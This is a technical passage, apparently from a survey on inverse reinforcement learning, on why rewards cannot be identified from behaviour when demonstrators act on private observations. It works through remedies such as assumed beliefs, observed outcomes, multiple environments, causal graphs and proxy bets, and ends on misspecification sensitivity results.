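| Looked and saw nobody | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Saw someone | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Both drivers brake if they haven't looked, drive on after seeing nobody, and brake after seeing someone. In each row, the calm driver's losses equal the anxious driver's multiplied by a single number (1, 0.914 or 10), so the same action is better for both drivers.

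A braking cost that depends on an unseen hazard looks contrived, but the example doesn't need it. Neither action changes whether the hazard is there, so subtracting 9.09 from both of the calm driver's losses in that state affects no choice. Braking then costs 0.909 in either state, and hitting the hazard costs 990.9. If braking costs 1 instead, hitting the hazard costs 1,090. This is an ordinary driver who expects fewer hazards than the anxious one and minds hitting them more. Many other drivers would also behave in the same way:

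| Initial belief in a hazard | Cost of hitting it, if braking costs 1 | Brakes if the belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,090 | 0.09% |
| 5% | 210 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 20% | 45 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 27 | 3.7% |

All of them brake unless what they see is more than 11 times as likely without a hazard as with one. If they choose perfectly, no amount of their behaviour could reveal anything beyond this threshold of 11.

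The differences matter when the reward is used with other information. Suppose an automated car adopts the driver's reward but has its own reliable estimate that the chance of a hazard is 0.5%. If the penalty for driving on when there is a hazard is 100, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for braking, so the car drives on. If the penalty is 1,090, the expected loss is 5.5 and the car brakes.

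### Many steps and noisy choices

The proof extends to many steps if the hidden state stays fixed, as the tiger's position does until the agent opens a door. Let W_h(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π when the hidden state is h. An agent with prior p chooses the policy that maximises Σ_h p(h) W_h(π). Changing the prior to p' and multiplying every reward in state h by p(h)/p'(h) leaves this sum unchanged for every policy, including policies that gather information first.

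In a single round of Tiger, for example, the agent could believe that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.8. Its rewards would be −0.625 for listening, 6.25 for opening the safe door and −62.5 for opening the tiger's door when the tiger is on the left, and four times as large when it is on the right. It would listen and open doors exactly like an agent that starts at 50:50 and has the same rewards whichever side the tiger is on, because the larger rewards and penalties when the tiger is on the right offset the belief that it is probably on the left.

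If the hidden state changes over time, the same substitution generally gives rewards that depend on the hidden state's whole history, not only its current value. A learner can block this form of the proof by ruling out such rewards, but that requires another assumption about the demonstrator.

Softmax choice depends on the size of the differences between actions as well as on their order, and the substitution multiplies those differences by a number that changes with the observation. This makes the two drivers behave differently, but only slightly. With σ = 1, the anxious driver brakes on 39.0% of passes after seeing nobody, and the calm driver, with the losses in the first table, brakes on 39.9%. A learner would need more than 10,000 passes on which the driver sees nobody to detect the difference reliably. If the learner doesn't know σ, it can't use this difference to tell the drivers apart,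 because the calm driver with σ = 0.914 also brakes on 39.0% of those passes, and both drivers brake practically every time they see someone.

A recording with several kinds of ambiguous sign could distinguish the drivers more clearly, but only if σ is the same after every observation. If the calm driver's σ were 0.914 after seeing nobody and 10 after seeing someone, the two drivers' behaviour would match exactly. Any separation therefore depends on the noise model, and there is little reason to trust the model that far, since people may well choose more carefully when more is at stake.

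### Money that is worth more in some states

Decision theorists found the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory assigns a person a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome. It identifies the probabilities only by assuming that utility is state-independent, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If utility depends on the state, a bet reveals only a combination of how likely the person thinks a state is and how much they value the prize in that state.

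Tsakas adapts an example from Savage's correspondence with the economist Robert Aumann. An illness has paralysed a man, who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%, since she would then lose $10,000 nine times for every time she gained $90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth nine times as much to her then, she must put his chance of recovery at 50%. If it is worth 81 times as much, she must put it at 10%.

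Economists who studied this problem include Jacques Drèze, from 1961, and Edi Karni, with colleagues in 1983. Both looked beyond ordinary bets for a solution. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Checking that a person's choices are consistent does not remove the problem. In the insurance example, a state-independent utility explains the wife's bets perfectly but may still be wrong. If she were risk-seeking only when her husband was well, no state-independent utility could explain her bets, and an analyst might notice this. Tsakas thinks researchers often confuse whether a state-independent utility fits a person's choices with whether it is the person's actual utility.

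Some theorists have replied that this hardly matters, because the state-independent version predicts the person's choices among bets just as well. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want the beliefs for other purposes. For example, an investor may ask what a property expert really expects house prices to do so that she can make her own investments, not predict the expert's. Similarly, an assistant that uses information a person lacks to act on their behalf needs that person's actual reward, not just any reward that predicts their choices.

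The problem is worse for inverse reinforcement learning than for betting experiments. An experimenter can pay the same sum in every state and argue that it is worth about the same in each. But a reward function R(s,a) depends on the state by definition, and driving on is worse for a driver when someone is in the road. The learner therefore can't assume that rewards are state-independent without discarding most of what it is trying to infer.

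### More unknowns than equations

Counting gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Rawat and Rust compare the number of quantities in a model of the demonstrator with the number of independent choice frequencies that the learner can record. For |S| states and |A| actions, they count

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns. These are the discount factor, the rewards, and the demonstrator's beliefs about what each action leads to. The recording supplies |S|(|A| − 1) frequencies. With 10 states and 3 actions, that makes 321 unknowns and 20 equations. Their article describes this as "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.

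The formula also miscounts the unknowns in two ways. It omits the constraint that transition probabilities must add up to 1, which would remove 30 unknowns in this example. It also includes rewards for only two of the three actions in each state, as if the learner already knew the reward for the third. Correcting both errors gives 301 unknowns, so the conclusion does not change.

Private observations widen the gap between unknowns and equations. If the 10 recorded states hide whether a pedestrian is present, the full model has 20 states and 1,201 unknowns, but the learner still records only 20 choice frequencies. The order of the driver's actions provides some more equations, since a driver who brakes four times in a row probably has a lasting reason. But the two proofs also apply to whole sequences, so no number of recorded sequences can separate the driver's rewards from its private observations.

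Economists had already established much of this. John Rust showed in 1994 that models of this kind are not identifiable in general. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly how much the analyst must assume. Even if people's beliefs about what will happen are correct, the analyst must fix the distribution of their unseen preference shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future value of an anchor action. Each way of fixing these gives a different set of rewards that fits the data equally well.

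Suppose a student goes to class on 95% of days. Under softmax with σ = 1, this implies that going is worth about 3 more than staying home. Suppose also that going leads to something worth 10 the next day.

| Discount factor | Value today of tomorrow's 10 | Inferred reward for class itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

A student who hates class but attends for its future benefits behaves the same way as one who enjoys class and ignores the future. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the general point that, for any model of a person who considers the future, there is a model of a person who ignores it that predicts the same choices.

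Magnac and Thesmar's results also bear on hidden information. The ambiguity grows if the distribution of the shocks can vary between recorded situations, just as it grew when σ could vary in the driving example. It also grows if the unseen part of preferences persists over time. They treat that part as taste, but a pedestrian who stays behind a van for several seconds would affect the data in a similar way.

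### A signal that names the action

The other proof needs even less. Suppose the learner has recorded how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, π(a|s). We can posit a private signal m that names action a with probability π(a|s), and a reward of 1 for taking the named action and 0 for any other. The best policy is then always to take the named action, which produces exactly the recorded frequencies. The signal can also depend on the full history, so the same construction can reproduce whole sequences of actions.

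This explanation makes the demonstrator perfectly rational, whatever they did. Because it would fit any behaviour equally well, the fit provides no evidence for it. Zambrano, in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, similarly concludes that an analyst who sees only a person's sequence of actions, and knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs, cannot rule out that the person is maximising expected utility over time.

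The learner can also add any reward for the things it did record and still fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose these added rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Disobeying the signal could then gain the demonstrator at most 20 in added reward, now and later, so a reward of more than 20 for obeying guarantees obedience. The driver who brakes beside half the vans could therefore love braking beside vans, hate it, or not care, because the reward for obeying the signal outweighs any of these preferences.

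The correct explanation of the driver has the same form as this construction, absurd as it sounds. A pedestrian is in effect a private signal to brake, and the driver finds it rewarding to act on that signal. Low blood pressure is likewise a private signal to the doctors to use Treatment A. So a learner can't rule out every private signal that determines the action. It has to judge which signals are plausible, and the recorded behaviour gives it no basis for doing so.

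Rewards, like private signals, can fit any recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward log π(a|s) always reproduces the recorded frequencies under softmax choice with σ = 1. This reward favours whatever the demonstrator usually does, and for the driver it gives vans the same false credit of 3.89.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When explanations can fit any behaviour, we usually prefer the simple ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides the explanation of a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes, biases and false beliefs. The learner starts with complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and has to split it into these two parts.

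Without further assumptions, any reward fits a person's behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner could behave arbitrarily there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result showing that, whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

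They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of something. Several strange pairs are very simple by this measure:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Brakes for pedestrians but wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what the driver does |
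| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do something else and never manages it |
| The true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The true reward with its sign reversed | Wants to hit pedestrians and always fails |

If a pair fits the behaviour, a short program can reproduce the behaviour by running the pair's planner on its reward. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. This applies to the shortest pair that fits, so each of those three is at most slightly longer than it. The last pair only adds two sign changes to the true one. These comparisons hold for any programming language in which those steps are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the true pair was the shortest, but only if they already knew which pair was true.

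That much is proved, but "slightly longer" can still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the true pair were only 10 bits shorter than a strange one, the prior would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the true pair is much longer than the strange ones. They argue for this but label it a conjecture. Their main reason is that the true pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. In one experiment, for example, recalling the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of each such bias, while the strange pairs don't represent any choice as a bias.

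The conjecture is open to doubt. If people's behaviour comes from goals and imperfect ways of pursuing them, the true planner and reward could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists, since they could replace every law of nature with a list of everything that happens. On the other hand, a brain may not divide neatly into one planner and one reward. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might have many parts, and a learner would still have to decide which of them count as what the person wants.

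A preference for simpler explanations can also mislead a learner about private observations without any of these strange pairs. If the learner has one choice from each pass, "this driver doesn't mind braking beside vans" fits the recording as well as the explanation with pedestrians does. It is also shorter, because it mentions nothing outside the recording, so the learner would wrongly choose it.

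### What realistic priors can exclude

Researchers who infer beliefs and rewards jointly can reply that no sensible learner considers every conceivable explanation. The food-truck model, for example, has no reward for obeying signals. A similar model of a driver could include pedestrians, brake lights and traffic signs, but leave out a hidden voice that says when to brake, or a driver who wants to hit people and always fails. People evidently use such knowledge, since they often agree about what others want.

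This is a good answer to the invented signal and to most of the pairs in the last table. Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept it. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity, and observation alone can't supply them. They also list evidence that such assumptions vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A prior based on human judgement would therefore depend partly on whose judgement it was and when they gave it.

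The reply works much less well against the trade between beliefs and rewards, because those alternatives are ordinary. Some drivers expect hazards and some don't, and some mind a collision more than others. Suppose a learner decides that realistic beliefs about a hazard lie between 5% and 20%. The penalty for hitting it could still be anywhere from 45 to 210. A learner that assumes the driver's belief matches the true frequency can narrow this to one number, but if the true frequency is 5% and the driver believes 10%, it infers a penalty of 210 instead of the correct 100.

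More data would not correct the error, because all these drivers would produce the same data. A learner that initially considers the anxious driver 20 times as probable as the calm one will still do so after a million passes, whichever driver it has been watching. The reply is therefore consistent with the main point, that only the prior separates the two drivers, not their behaviour.

The learner can still infer from behaviour that the driver brakes unless the evidence against a hazard is more than 11 to 1. This relates the driver's belief to the penalty for a collision, so if the learner could find out either one in some other way, it could calculate the other.

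## Which extra assumptions or data separate them

Suppose braking costs the driver c, hitting someone costs L, and the driver puts the chance of a hazard at p before looking. For the driver who brakes unless the evidence against a hazard is more than 11 to 1,

L/c = 1 + 11 × (1 − p)/p

The learner can infer the 11 from behaviour if it knows how strong each piece of evidence was. It then needs either p or L/c from another source.

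### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists often get p by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. If 10% of the vans in a count have pedestrians behind them, then L is 100 times c. The count can come from a separate survey of the street instead of the demonstrated passes. Rawat and Rust describe rational expectations as a strong identifying assumption.

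It is also harder to apply than it looks, because the true frequency depends on what else the driver knows. Suppose a fifth of the passes happen when schools close, and there are pedestrians behind 30% of vans then and 5% at other times, for an average of 10%. A driver who knows this, and whose penalty is always 100c, brakes at closing time unless the evidence against a hazard is more than 42 to 1. At other times the threshold is about 5 to 1. A learner that uses the 10% average throughout infers a penalty of 383c at closing time and 48c otherwise. The driver's beliefs are correct and the penalty never changes, but the learner attributes the effect of knowing school hours to a change in the penalty.

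Splitting the count by hour would solve this, because recordings have timestamps. It would not help if the driver had noticed a school bus that the recording missed, because the learner has to know what the driver knew to use the right frequency.

### Seeing the true state afterwards

Sometimes the learner can find out later what the demonstrator faced. Suppose a camera behind the vans shows a pedestrian on 95% of the passes where the driver braked and on 0.5% of the passes where the driver did not. The learner still doesn't know what the driver saw on any pass.

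Whenever the driver braked, braking must have seemed at least as good as driving on, so c was at most the driver's belief in a pedestrian multiplied by L. If the driver's beliefs were correct given what they saw, those beliefs average 95% over the passes where they braked. So c can't be more than 0.95L. The same argument for the other passes shows that c is at least 0.005L:

0.005 ≤ c/L ≤ 0.95

If the penalty for braking is 1, the penalty for a collision is between 1.05 and 200. The previous section listed five drivers whose behaviour was identical. These bounds rule out the two with collision penalties of 210 and 1,090, and leave those with 100, 45 and 27.

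The economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin derived this condition for any number of states and actions. Let P(s|a) be how often the state turned out to be s when the person chose a. For every action a that the person took and every alternative b, the rewards u must satisfy

Σ_s P(s|a) [u(s,a) − u(s,b)] ≥ 0

Caplin and Dean (2015) added a condition for people who choose how much attention to give a decision. It excludes, for example, someone who looks more carefully when less is at stake.

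The bounds are widest when the driver sees best, as these invented figures show:

| | Pedestrian present when the driver braked | Pedestrian present when the driver didn't | Penalty for a collision, if braking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver sees everyone | 100% | 0% | More than 1 |
| Clear day | 95% | 0.5% | 1.05 to 200 |
| Fog | 30% | 2% | 3.3 to 50 |

A driver who can see everyone on the road shows only that they consider a collision worse than braking. In fog, the driver's decisions also show how much risk they accept, because they must act on weak evidence. A learner with recordings of the same driver in both conditions can use the narrower range of possible rewards from the fog recording, provided that fog doesn't change how undesirable the driver finds braking.

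This method still assumes that the driver's beliefs are correct. Suppose a driver with a penalty of 100 thinks that 0.5% of apparently empty kerbs hide someone, when the truth is 3%. The driver keeps going, the video shows pedestrians on 3% of those passes, and the learner concludes that the penalty is at most 33. The learner must also find out the true state whichever action the person took. If a hospital tests only the patients its doctors treat, the learner can't tell how many of the others were ill and gets only one of the two bounds.

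### Tennis servers and a known reward

The learner can instead hold the reward fixed and allow the demonstrator's beliefs to be wrong. This works only as well as the learner knows the reward, so researchers have looked for people whose goal is obvious.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies professional servers, who choose whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and presumably want to win the game. The data cover ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves each. The researchers used the results of those serves to estimate how likely a serve in each direction was to go in and to win the point. They then looked for beliefs about the same probabilities that would make the server's actual choices close to optimal.

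The two sets of probabilities differed. If Nadal had used the actual probabilities to choose his serves against Djokovic, his chance of winning a service game would have risen from 71% to about 92%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers win less often than they could mainly because they misjudge their own and the receiver's strengths, not because they plan badly. If so, even experts with thousands of repetitions and a lot of money at stake don't have rational expectations.

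The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the researchers assume the server plans. The table shows the share of service games each player won and the share implied by the beliefs inferred under two such assumptions.

| Server and receiver | Games won | If the server plans for the current point | If the server plans for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
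| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 89% | 87% | 76% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

A learner that assumed Nadal planned for the whole game would infer that he was very pessimistic about his serve. The model in which servers care about the whole game, which matches the reward that seemed obvious, fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. Planning for the current point fitted best for four, and planning for the current serve for three. For the other two, a model that made no assumption about goals did better than all of these. The researchers fitted the inferred beliefs jointly to the servers' choices and the results of the serves, which probably pulls the beliefs towards the truth and makes servers look better informed than they are.

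Researchers disagree about whether servers make mistakes at all. If both players play perfectly, every direction the server uses should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely, and women's somewhat less well. Anderson and colleagues reached a different conclusion, which they attribute to accounting for the directions of previous serves. They rejected equal win rates on points for nine of the ten pairings when they included that information, but for only two when they left it out. However, for eight pairings they found no significant evidence that previous directions affected the results of serves. They suggest that receivers cancel the effect by adjusting their position. This is possible, but the case for mistaken beliefs then depends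 on an effect that is hard to detect in the results.

The reward may also be less obvious than it seems. If a server enjoys winning with an ace, or saves a favourite serve for a crucial point, the learner would mistake that preference for a false belief.

### A known reward for one action

Researchers often can't specify the whole reward in advance, but the value of one action may be obvious. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serial fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers set both the immediate and future value of stopping to zero. This assumption lets them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next one.

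If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, so the learner can't detect the error from the fit. Suppose the learner assumes that stopping is worth 0, but in the evening it is worth 2 because readers have better things to do. An episode worth 3 then has an advantage of only 1 over stopping, so the learner infers that the episode is worth 1 and that readers enjoy episodes less in the evening. In a one-step choice like this, the learner could still predict how many readers would stop if each episode cost more, because that depends only on the difference in value between reading and stopping. But it would be wrong about how much readers would lose if the service closed its archive.

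When the demonstrator has a private observation, the learner needs to know the anchor's value in every hidden state, and even that wasn't enough in the warehouse worker example.

### Watching the same person in different environments

The student in the previous section went to class on 95% of days, which was consistent with both hating class and enjoying it. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each class earns a credit the next day. Let r be the reward for class itself and v the value of the credit. With σ = 1, the log-odds of attending are about 3, so r + 0.9v = 3. The next term, a class earns the credit only half the time, and attendance falls to 18%, so r + 0.45v = −1.5. Solving the two equations gives v = 10 and r = −6, so the student hates class and attends for the credit.

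Cao and colleagues prove a general version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). The adjustments to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged depend on T and γ, so they differ in a second environment with a different T or γ. The true reward has to fit both environments. If adding a constant is the only adjustment that leaves behaviour unchanged in both, the learner knows the reward up to that constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and three environments, including the case in which only γ changes.

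*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents an algorithm for a learner that can watch the agent in any environment it chooses. The number of environments the learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. If only some environments are available, the paper suggests choosing the one that would rule out the most rewards.

These results assume that the learner records everything the demonstrator acts on. Suppose the student's friends say which lectures will be good, and the student attends only those. If 5% of lectures are bad in the first term and 82% in the second, this can explain both attendance rates even if the credit has no effect. The private signal from the previous section, which names the action to take, works the same way. The learner can posit a new signal for each environment, so adding environments doesn't help if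 the signals can change between them.

New environments help if the demonstrator's signal stays the same. If the lecturers stay the same between terms and only the credit rule changes, it is reasonable to attribute the fall in attendance to the rule. A researcher studying drivers should therefore keep the same street and change something drivers care about, such as the penalty for being late, rather than move them to a street with different pedestrians and sight lines. Even this may change the signal, since drivers in a hurry may look less carefully.

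A second environment can also show that the learner's observations are missing something. If the same driver drives in two districts and pedestrians stand behind vans more often in one of them, no single reward for braking beside vans fits both recordings.

### Treating private influences as independent noise

If private influences are shocks independent of the recorded state and of each other, as in the economists' version of softmax choice, any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the rewards. This assumption fails in the example of the pedestrian behind the van.

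Letting the average shock differ between states does not solve the problem by itself. The 3.89 units that the learner attributes to vans would then be the sum of their effect on the reward and their effect on the average shock, and the learner can infer only that sum from behaviour.

Letting shocks persist can help much more. Rawat and Rust mention several computationally demanding methods for estimating models with persistent shocks. Suppose again that each pass has four time steps and that any pedestrian stays put. The driver brakes on 99% of steps with a pedestrian and 1% of steps without one. The learner assumes that a hidden cause is either present or absent for the whole pass, and that the remaining noise is independent from step to step. The recordings then fall into two groups, one with nearly constant braking and one with almost none. The first makes up half the passes beside vans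 and 2% of the others. Within each group, the driver behaves the same whether or not there is a van, so the learner stops attributing the braking to vans.

The driver's slips distinguish this explanation from a habit of continuing the previous action. After a slip, a driver who can see a pedestrian goes back to braking, but a driver with the habit would probably continue the mistaken action.

This separation depends on the assumption that the cause lasts and the noise doesn't, so it fails if pedestrians come and go during a pass. Even when the assumption holds, the learner discovers only that drivers have some lasting reason to brake that is more common near vans, not that the reason is a pedestrian.

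### Drawing the causal graph

A learner with the correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, can work out whether its recording is enough to copy the demonstrator safely, as in the tail-light example.

In the car-horn example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a learner with cameras on all the surrounding cars can match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, no policy scores more than 0.5. The learner can tell this in advance from the causal graph, and so knows to add a camera instead of collecting more data.

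Whether a learner can imitate the expert is harder to judge when the learner acts more than once. The same paper describes an expert who sets two switches in a problem with two hidden coins. The expert succeeds if the switches differ when the second coin shows heads and match when it shows tails. The expert sees the first coin and sets the first switch to match it. The recording then shows whether the two coins differ, and the expert sets the second switch to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The expert always succeeds, but a learner that can't see the first coin succeeds only half the time, even though the graph passes the standard test for estimating the effects of a series of actions. In other graphs, a good choice at the second step makes up for an unavoidable mistake at the first. The paper gives an exact test that covers both cases. It finds a way to imitate the expert whenever the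 graph allows one.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach from copying actions to inverse reinforcement learning. The learner also has partial knowledge of the reward, such as its mathematical form. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that a learner with this knowledge can find a policy that does at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. This may be enough for someone who wants a machine to drive well, but it doesn't tell the learner how much the driver minds a collision, because the same policy can be good under every reward that fits the data.

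The main weakness is that the learner has to get the graph from someone who knows the street, because different graphs can fit the same recording. For example, a graph in which vans affect drivers directly can fit as well as one in which they do so through a hidden pedestrian. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge isn't always available, and use partial identification, which gives a range of possible answers rather than one.

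### Bets, proxies and questions about other people

When the demonstrator can answer questions, the learner can offer choices that reveal the demonstrator's beliefs separately from the reward. Tsakas designs such choices for the wife of the paralysed man. Her bets on his recovery were hard to interpret because money might be worth more to her if he recovers.

Suppose he takes part in a drug trial, and she knows only that he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Instead of asking her to bet on his recovery, the researcher asks her to bet on whether he got the placebo, once on the assumption that he recovers and once on the assumption that he doesn't. Within each case, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so her bets reveal her beliefs. Say she puts the chance of a placebo at 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. These have to average 50%, so her overall chance of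 recovery, q, satisfies

0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.5

This gives q = 0.25. The chance that he both got the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so his chance of recovery with a placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. That is also her belief without any trial, since a placebo does nothing. Her indifference about the insurance then shows that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

The trial is a proxy, an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake but that is connected to the event of interest. Tsakas suggests an easier kind of proxy, such as a prediction from a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan. The method fails if the person cares about the proxy itself, for instance because the drug has side effects. The method also relies on her updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule, or on extra data about how she departs from it.

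Even with a complete list of someone's beliefs, the learner can't identify their sensor. Suppose doctors who examine a patient end up either 75% or 25% sure of an infection. They may have started at 50% and used a sign that is right 75% of the time. Or they may have started at 60% and used a sign that appears in 87.5% of infected patients and 43.75% of the others. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Libgober, 2023) shows that asking the doctors about one another can distinguish these cases. A doctor who is 75% sure should expect 62.5% of colleagues to be equally sure in the first case and 76.6% in the second. If the learner also has the less confident doctors' answers, it can calculate both the starting belief and the sensor. This assumes that all the doctors started with the same belief and received independent evidence of the same kind. If starting beliefs can vary with the evidence, any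 set of answers is possible.

A researcher can learn a driver's beliefs without asking about them by changing the options on offer. Before the driver passes each van in a simulator, the researcher could offer a choice between a fixed sum and £100 if someone is behind the van. If the driver takes the bet on 40% of passes when the fixed sum is £20, and on 10% when it is £90, then they put the chance that someone is there above 20% on 40% of passes and above 90% on 10%. If the driver also brakes on 40% of passes, and does so whenever that chance seems high enough, the threshold for braking is 20% and the driver's penalty for a collision is five times the penalty for braking. The economist Jay Lu proved in 2016 that choices from enough such menus identify the whole distribution of a person's private beliefs. The result requires each prize to be worth the same in every state. The driver must also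 look just as carefully whatever the menu, which is doubtful when there is £100 at stake.

### The remedies compared

| Assumption or data | What it identifies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match true frequencies | The size of the penalty, given how the person responds to evidence | The person is mistaken, or knows something that changes the frequency |
| The true state, recorded afterwards | Bounds on the reward, without knowing what the person saw | Beliefs are wrong, or the learner sees the state only after some actions |
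| A known reward | Beliefs, given how far ahead the person plans | The person has other goals or a shorter horizon |
| An anchor action | The other rewards, if nothing is hidden | The anchor's value is wrong, and the model still fits |
| Several environments | The reward up to a constant, if nothing is hidden | Private signals change with the environment |
| Independent noise | Differences in long-run value between actions | A hidden cause lasts, or is more common in some recorded states |
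| A known causal graph | Whether the learner can match the demonstrator, and with which variables | The graph is wrong, and the recording can't show it |
| A proxy event | Beliefs, and then the reward | The person cares about the proxy |
| Beliefs about other people's beliefs | The starting belief and the sensor | People start with different beliefs |
| Varied menus of bets | How often the person holds each belief | Prizes are worth more in some states, or the bets change where people look |

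## How far the reward is distorted, and whether missing information can be measured

Each of these remedies can fail, so it matters how wrong the reward becomes when the learner's model of the demonstrator is slightly off. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, but Skalse and Abate warn that it may be "practically insurmountable" if a slight error can ruin the reward. Each possibility has proofs that seem to support it.

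### Errors that leave the best action intact

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator's behaviour are harmless when data is unlimited. An error is harmless if the learned reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one. For a learner that assumes softmax choice, and a demonstrator that sometimes takes every action, this holds exactly when the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state is the best one. A learner that assumes strict optimality has no such tolerance for the demonstrator's mistakes.

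A stricter test requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones. The softmax learner can still pass this test if it is wrong about the amount of noise, σ, but not if it is wrong about anything else.

Private observations can violate even the lenient condition. In this framework the policy and the reward depend only on the recorded state, so the closest answer to correct is the true reward averaged over what the recording omits. Suppose the cautious driver, with the same penalties of 3 for braking and 20 for a collision, sees every pedestrian. If there are pedestrians behind 30% of vans, the driver brakes beside 30% of vans, and a softmax learner infers that driving on is better by 0.85 units. But for a car that can't see behind the van, braking is better by 3 units on average, so the driver's most frequent action is the wrong one for the learner to copy.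 This can happen whenever a hidden event is uncommon but carries a large penalty if ignored. The warehouse worker is a milder case, because walking straight is both the most frequent action and the better one on average.

### Small errors with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how differently two rewards rank policies. Their scale runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards, and ignores the rewards' overall size. They prove that under softmax choice, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can shift the inferred reward by almost 1 on this scale.

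The simplest example is a person who barely prefers one action to another. With σ = 1, someone who prefers an action by 0.001 units chooses it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the learner's model could make it mistake one person for the other. The distance between their rewards is 1, but neither would lose much from the mistake.

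Private observations create the same near-ties even when the demonstrator cares a great deal. If the driver brakes for every pedestrian and there are pedestrians behind 51% of vans, the learner infers a slight preference for braking beside vans. At 49%, it infers a slight preference for driving on. A machine that always takes the action it infers to be better would brake at every van in the first case and at none in the second, although the driver has strong reasons on every pass.

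Skalse and Abate also show that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can leave the learner with a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. In their earlier paper, they had expected nearly correct values to give similar rewards. In an invented example, a person with a discount factor of 0.91 avoids a place that gives a reward of −10 on entry and that everyone must leave after one step. A learner that assumes 0.90 can explain this with a reward of −1,810 for entering and +2,000 for leaving, since 0.90 × 2,000 − 1,810 = −10. At the correct discount factor, the same rewards make a visit worth 0.91 × 2,000 − 1,810 = +10, so a machine using them would seek the place out.

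Hardly anyone has preferences like that. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might remove such cases, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

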